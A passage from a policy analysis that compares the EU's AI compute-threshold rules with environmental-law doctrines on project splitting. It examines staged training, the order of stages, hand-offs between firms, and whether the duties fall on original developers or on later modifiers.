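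The independent utility test would work less well. If the developer has sold the two-stage model to customers, that model was worth making on its own, so the third stage looks like a separate project. Almost any intermediate model can attract some users, so a developer could pass the test by briefly releasing each version.

The reasoning behind that test is more useful for deciding when a developer should notify the Commission of a third stage it has only discussed. In the Idaho logging case, the sales were certain enough to study because they were certain enough to justify a road. If a developer's budget for the first stage relies on income from the finished three-stage model, the third stage is probably likely enough that the developer should notify the Commission. An official could check this by asking to see the budget.

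Cumulative assessment never adds the figures for the three stages together, so the model would not cross the limit. Such an assessment is much easier for one model than for two wind farms, because testing the finished model covers the combined result of all three stages, but someone must still have a duty to test it.

This approach could also address the joint effect of many separate models, which compute totals do not measure. Fifty firms might each sell a small model with the same weakness, all far below the 10^25 limit. *Regulating a Thousand Cuts*, a book on cumulative environmental problems, warns against overlooking minor actions that together do significant harm, though it also lists the cost of intervening as a difficulty. Lowering the compute limit enough to cover all fifty models would be a very expensive way to find a shared weakness.

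There is little reason to use a look-back period here, because the effect of the first stage's training remains in the weights however much time passes. If the third stage came three years and a month after the first, the Irish forestry rule would drop the first stage and count only 5 × 10^24 FLOP. An AI developer would, however, lose more by waiting than a landowner would, because a three-year-old model is badly out of date.

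### The order of the stages

Austria's formula excludes any new project smaller than 25% of the threshold, here 2.5 × 10^24. The second stage meets that minimum, but it brings the total to 9 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold of 10^25. The third stage takes the total over the threshold but is smaller than the 25% minimum, so the formula does not apply.

Swapping the last two stages changes the result, even though the total training compute stays the same. The stage of 2 × 10^24 now comes second and is not examined. The stage of 3 × 10^24 comes last, passes the minimum and brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, so the authority examines it.

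Europe's one-third rule has the same weakness when three unrelated firms train the model. Nobody has to notify if the stages run in the original order, but if the order is reversed, the last firm adds 37.5% of the compute already used, becomes a provider and apparently has to count all the compute used to produce the weights. The 15% proposal works in either order, because each later stage exceeds 15% of what came before. Adding up instalments matters more than the exact percentage, because a chain of small enough steps can stay below any minimum share that applies to each step separately.

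### Coordination and borders

Chile's ban would help where firms cooperate in secret. Suppose the developer's main shareholder sets up a new company to carry out the third stage, and the developer transfers the weights to it before releasing the model to anyone else. The EU guidelines cover this if the company acts on the developer's behalf, but that may be hard to prove. Under the ban, shared engineers and a handover just below 10^25 could be evidence of a common plan, as the shared representative was in the Chilean gravel case. The ban would not cover a model trained by two firms that had no contact with each other, because they would not have split a project.

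The exception for staged projects may be more useful than the ban on project splitting, because developers who rely on it have to announce their later stages. In Europe, the Commission may know nothing about the first two stages when the third begins. Advance notice would help officials, but a developer whose plans change every few months would often give notice of training that never happens.

National borders cause fewer problems here than they did for the power line between Italy and Austria. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a commentary on AI policy, describes how developers could spread one training run over several data centres, for example by using two gigawatts at each of five sites instead of ten at one, and suggests that this challenges compute thresholds. The EU rule still works fairly well in law, because its duties depend on whether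 the model reaches the European market, not on where the computers are. Compute used at five sites in five countries still counts towards one total, but the total is harder to check because the records are also spread across the five sites.

A border can affect who is responsible, though. Suppose an American developer trains the first two stages and clearly excludes its model from the EU. A second firm adds the third stage and sells a product containing the model in Europe. Under the guidelines, the second firm is then treated as the model's provider, so its own training apparently counts towards the total and it must notify. If the developer had allowed its model into the EU, the second firm would normally have had no such duty. It is hard to see why the same 2 × 10^24 FLOP should matter more in the first case than in the second.

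### Where the comparison breaks down

Environmental effects often do not add up exactly. Two housing estates may flood a stream together, or they may drain into different streams and not affect each other, so Austria examines the likely harm after adding up the hectares. A model's training compute does add up exactly, but the figures that go into the sum are rough. The hypothetical model exceeds the limit by only 10%, well within the 30% error that the EU guidelines allow.

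The risks of the stages cannot simply be added together either. By the formula behind the 15% rule, the third stage would reduce the model's loss by about 3%, which seems unlikely to make a safe model dangerous. But Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge exceptions, citing a technique that greatly improved a model's performance with 0.1% to 1% of its original compute. A small amount of training can also remove a model's safeguards. The Commission's procedure makes some allowance for this uncertainty. When a provider argues that its model is not among the most advanced, the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the limit.

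A model can also be traced to the earlier models it was built from, whereas neighbouring building projects may share nothing but their location. This removes much of the argument about which works belong together, because later training either starts from the earlier weights or does not. But many models can be built from the same base. At the end of 2024, the public library Hugging Face listed over a million models, including more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. If 100 firms each added 2 × 10^24 FLOP to the same base of 9 × 10^24, each would have a model of 1.1 × 10^25. The totals would sum to 1.1 × 10^27, about five times the computation actually performed. Counting the base in all 100 models is reasonable because each has the base's abilities, although it would be absurd to count one field in 100 planning applications.

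Developers do not always disclose which model they started from. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that the coding company Cursor confirmed in March 2026 that its Composer 2 model started from Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but only after users had spotted references to Kimi. Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute came from the base model. Its own training therefore used about three times the original compute, or nine times the one-third limit, so the idea that modifiers make only minor adjustments is already out of date. If the first stage of the invented model were likewise a quarter of the final total, that total would be 2.4 × 10^25.

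According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the next version also started from Kimi K2.5, so it may have branched from that model rather than built on Composer 2. If it took no weights from Composer 2, the training that went only into Composer 2 does not count towards Composer 2.5, even though the engineers presumably learned much from that work. A regulator would need to know which model each version started from, because the order of release does not reveal it.

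Later training may also be unplanned when the first stage begins, as Tennessee Gas said of its later pipeline upgrades. The EU guidelines, much like the American court, count everything once the whole scheme becomes visible. Counting late does less damage here than in most environmental cases, because testers can examine a finished model and the developer can still change it, while nobody can put back a drained bog. This does not hold if the model's weights are already public, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

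The largest difference is that an EIA comes before consent, so a developer who splits a project can get a permit without waiting for the assessment. Most AI duties are not tied to a permit. The Commission can evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it, as Stan reported, but a provider does not need its approval to start training or selling. A company that splits its training escapes notification, testing and risk management, duties that continue for as long as the model is in use. The authority therefore has more chances than a planning officer to correct an early mistake, but it has less information because nobody has to file an application for a model below the limit.

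### Who should act when a later firm crosses the limit

Suppose again that the developer stops at 9 × 10^24 and an unrelated firm adds the last 2 × 10^24. Under a rule like Austria's, the firm would bear the duty because it came last. The justification is the same as for housing, since only the last firm can still decide not to go ahead. It is also the only one with the finished model to test. The Commission has accepted part of this reasoning, saying that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a large modification will change a model's systemic risk.

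The case against it is that the last firm may be the least able to do the work. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that firms that modify models may know too little about the original to find or reduce the risks. The original developer cannot predict every modification. Williams et al. would start with voluntary guidance and with duties on the original developer to limit the risks of modification. They would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

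A compromise could borrow Austria's two steps. The firm that crosses the limit would notify the Commission, which would have a few weeks to check whether the last stage had changed the model's abilities or risks. The firm would take on the full duties only if the check found such a change. The original developer would have to tell firms that build on its model how much compute it had used, since they could not otherwise know whether they had crossed the limit. This two-step process would fit the view in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) that a threshold should be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". However, the check could become a formality, as it may have done in Austria.

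Cost matters more in Europe than in the American proposals. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of 10^26 FLOP, the American limit, at around 100 million dollars. They argued that their rule would spare small organisations because 15% of that compute would cost over 15 million. At the same price, the third stage of the invented model costs about 2 million, and a medium-sized company could afford that without having any staff who can assess systemic risk. As a Commission spokesperson told The Stack, many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own. They could notify with little effort, but running a full risk programme for somebody else's model would be a substantial burden.

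Putting the whole duty on the original developer would cause a different problem for open models. Below the systemic-risk level, the EU exempts openly licensed models from some documentation duties, but only if the licence lets anyone modify the model freely. A developer responsible for every later stage would want to forbid large modifications, but doing so would forfeit the exemption. If the developer kept the licence open, someone else could train the model past 10^25 FLOP without the developer's knowledge.
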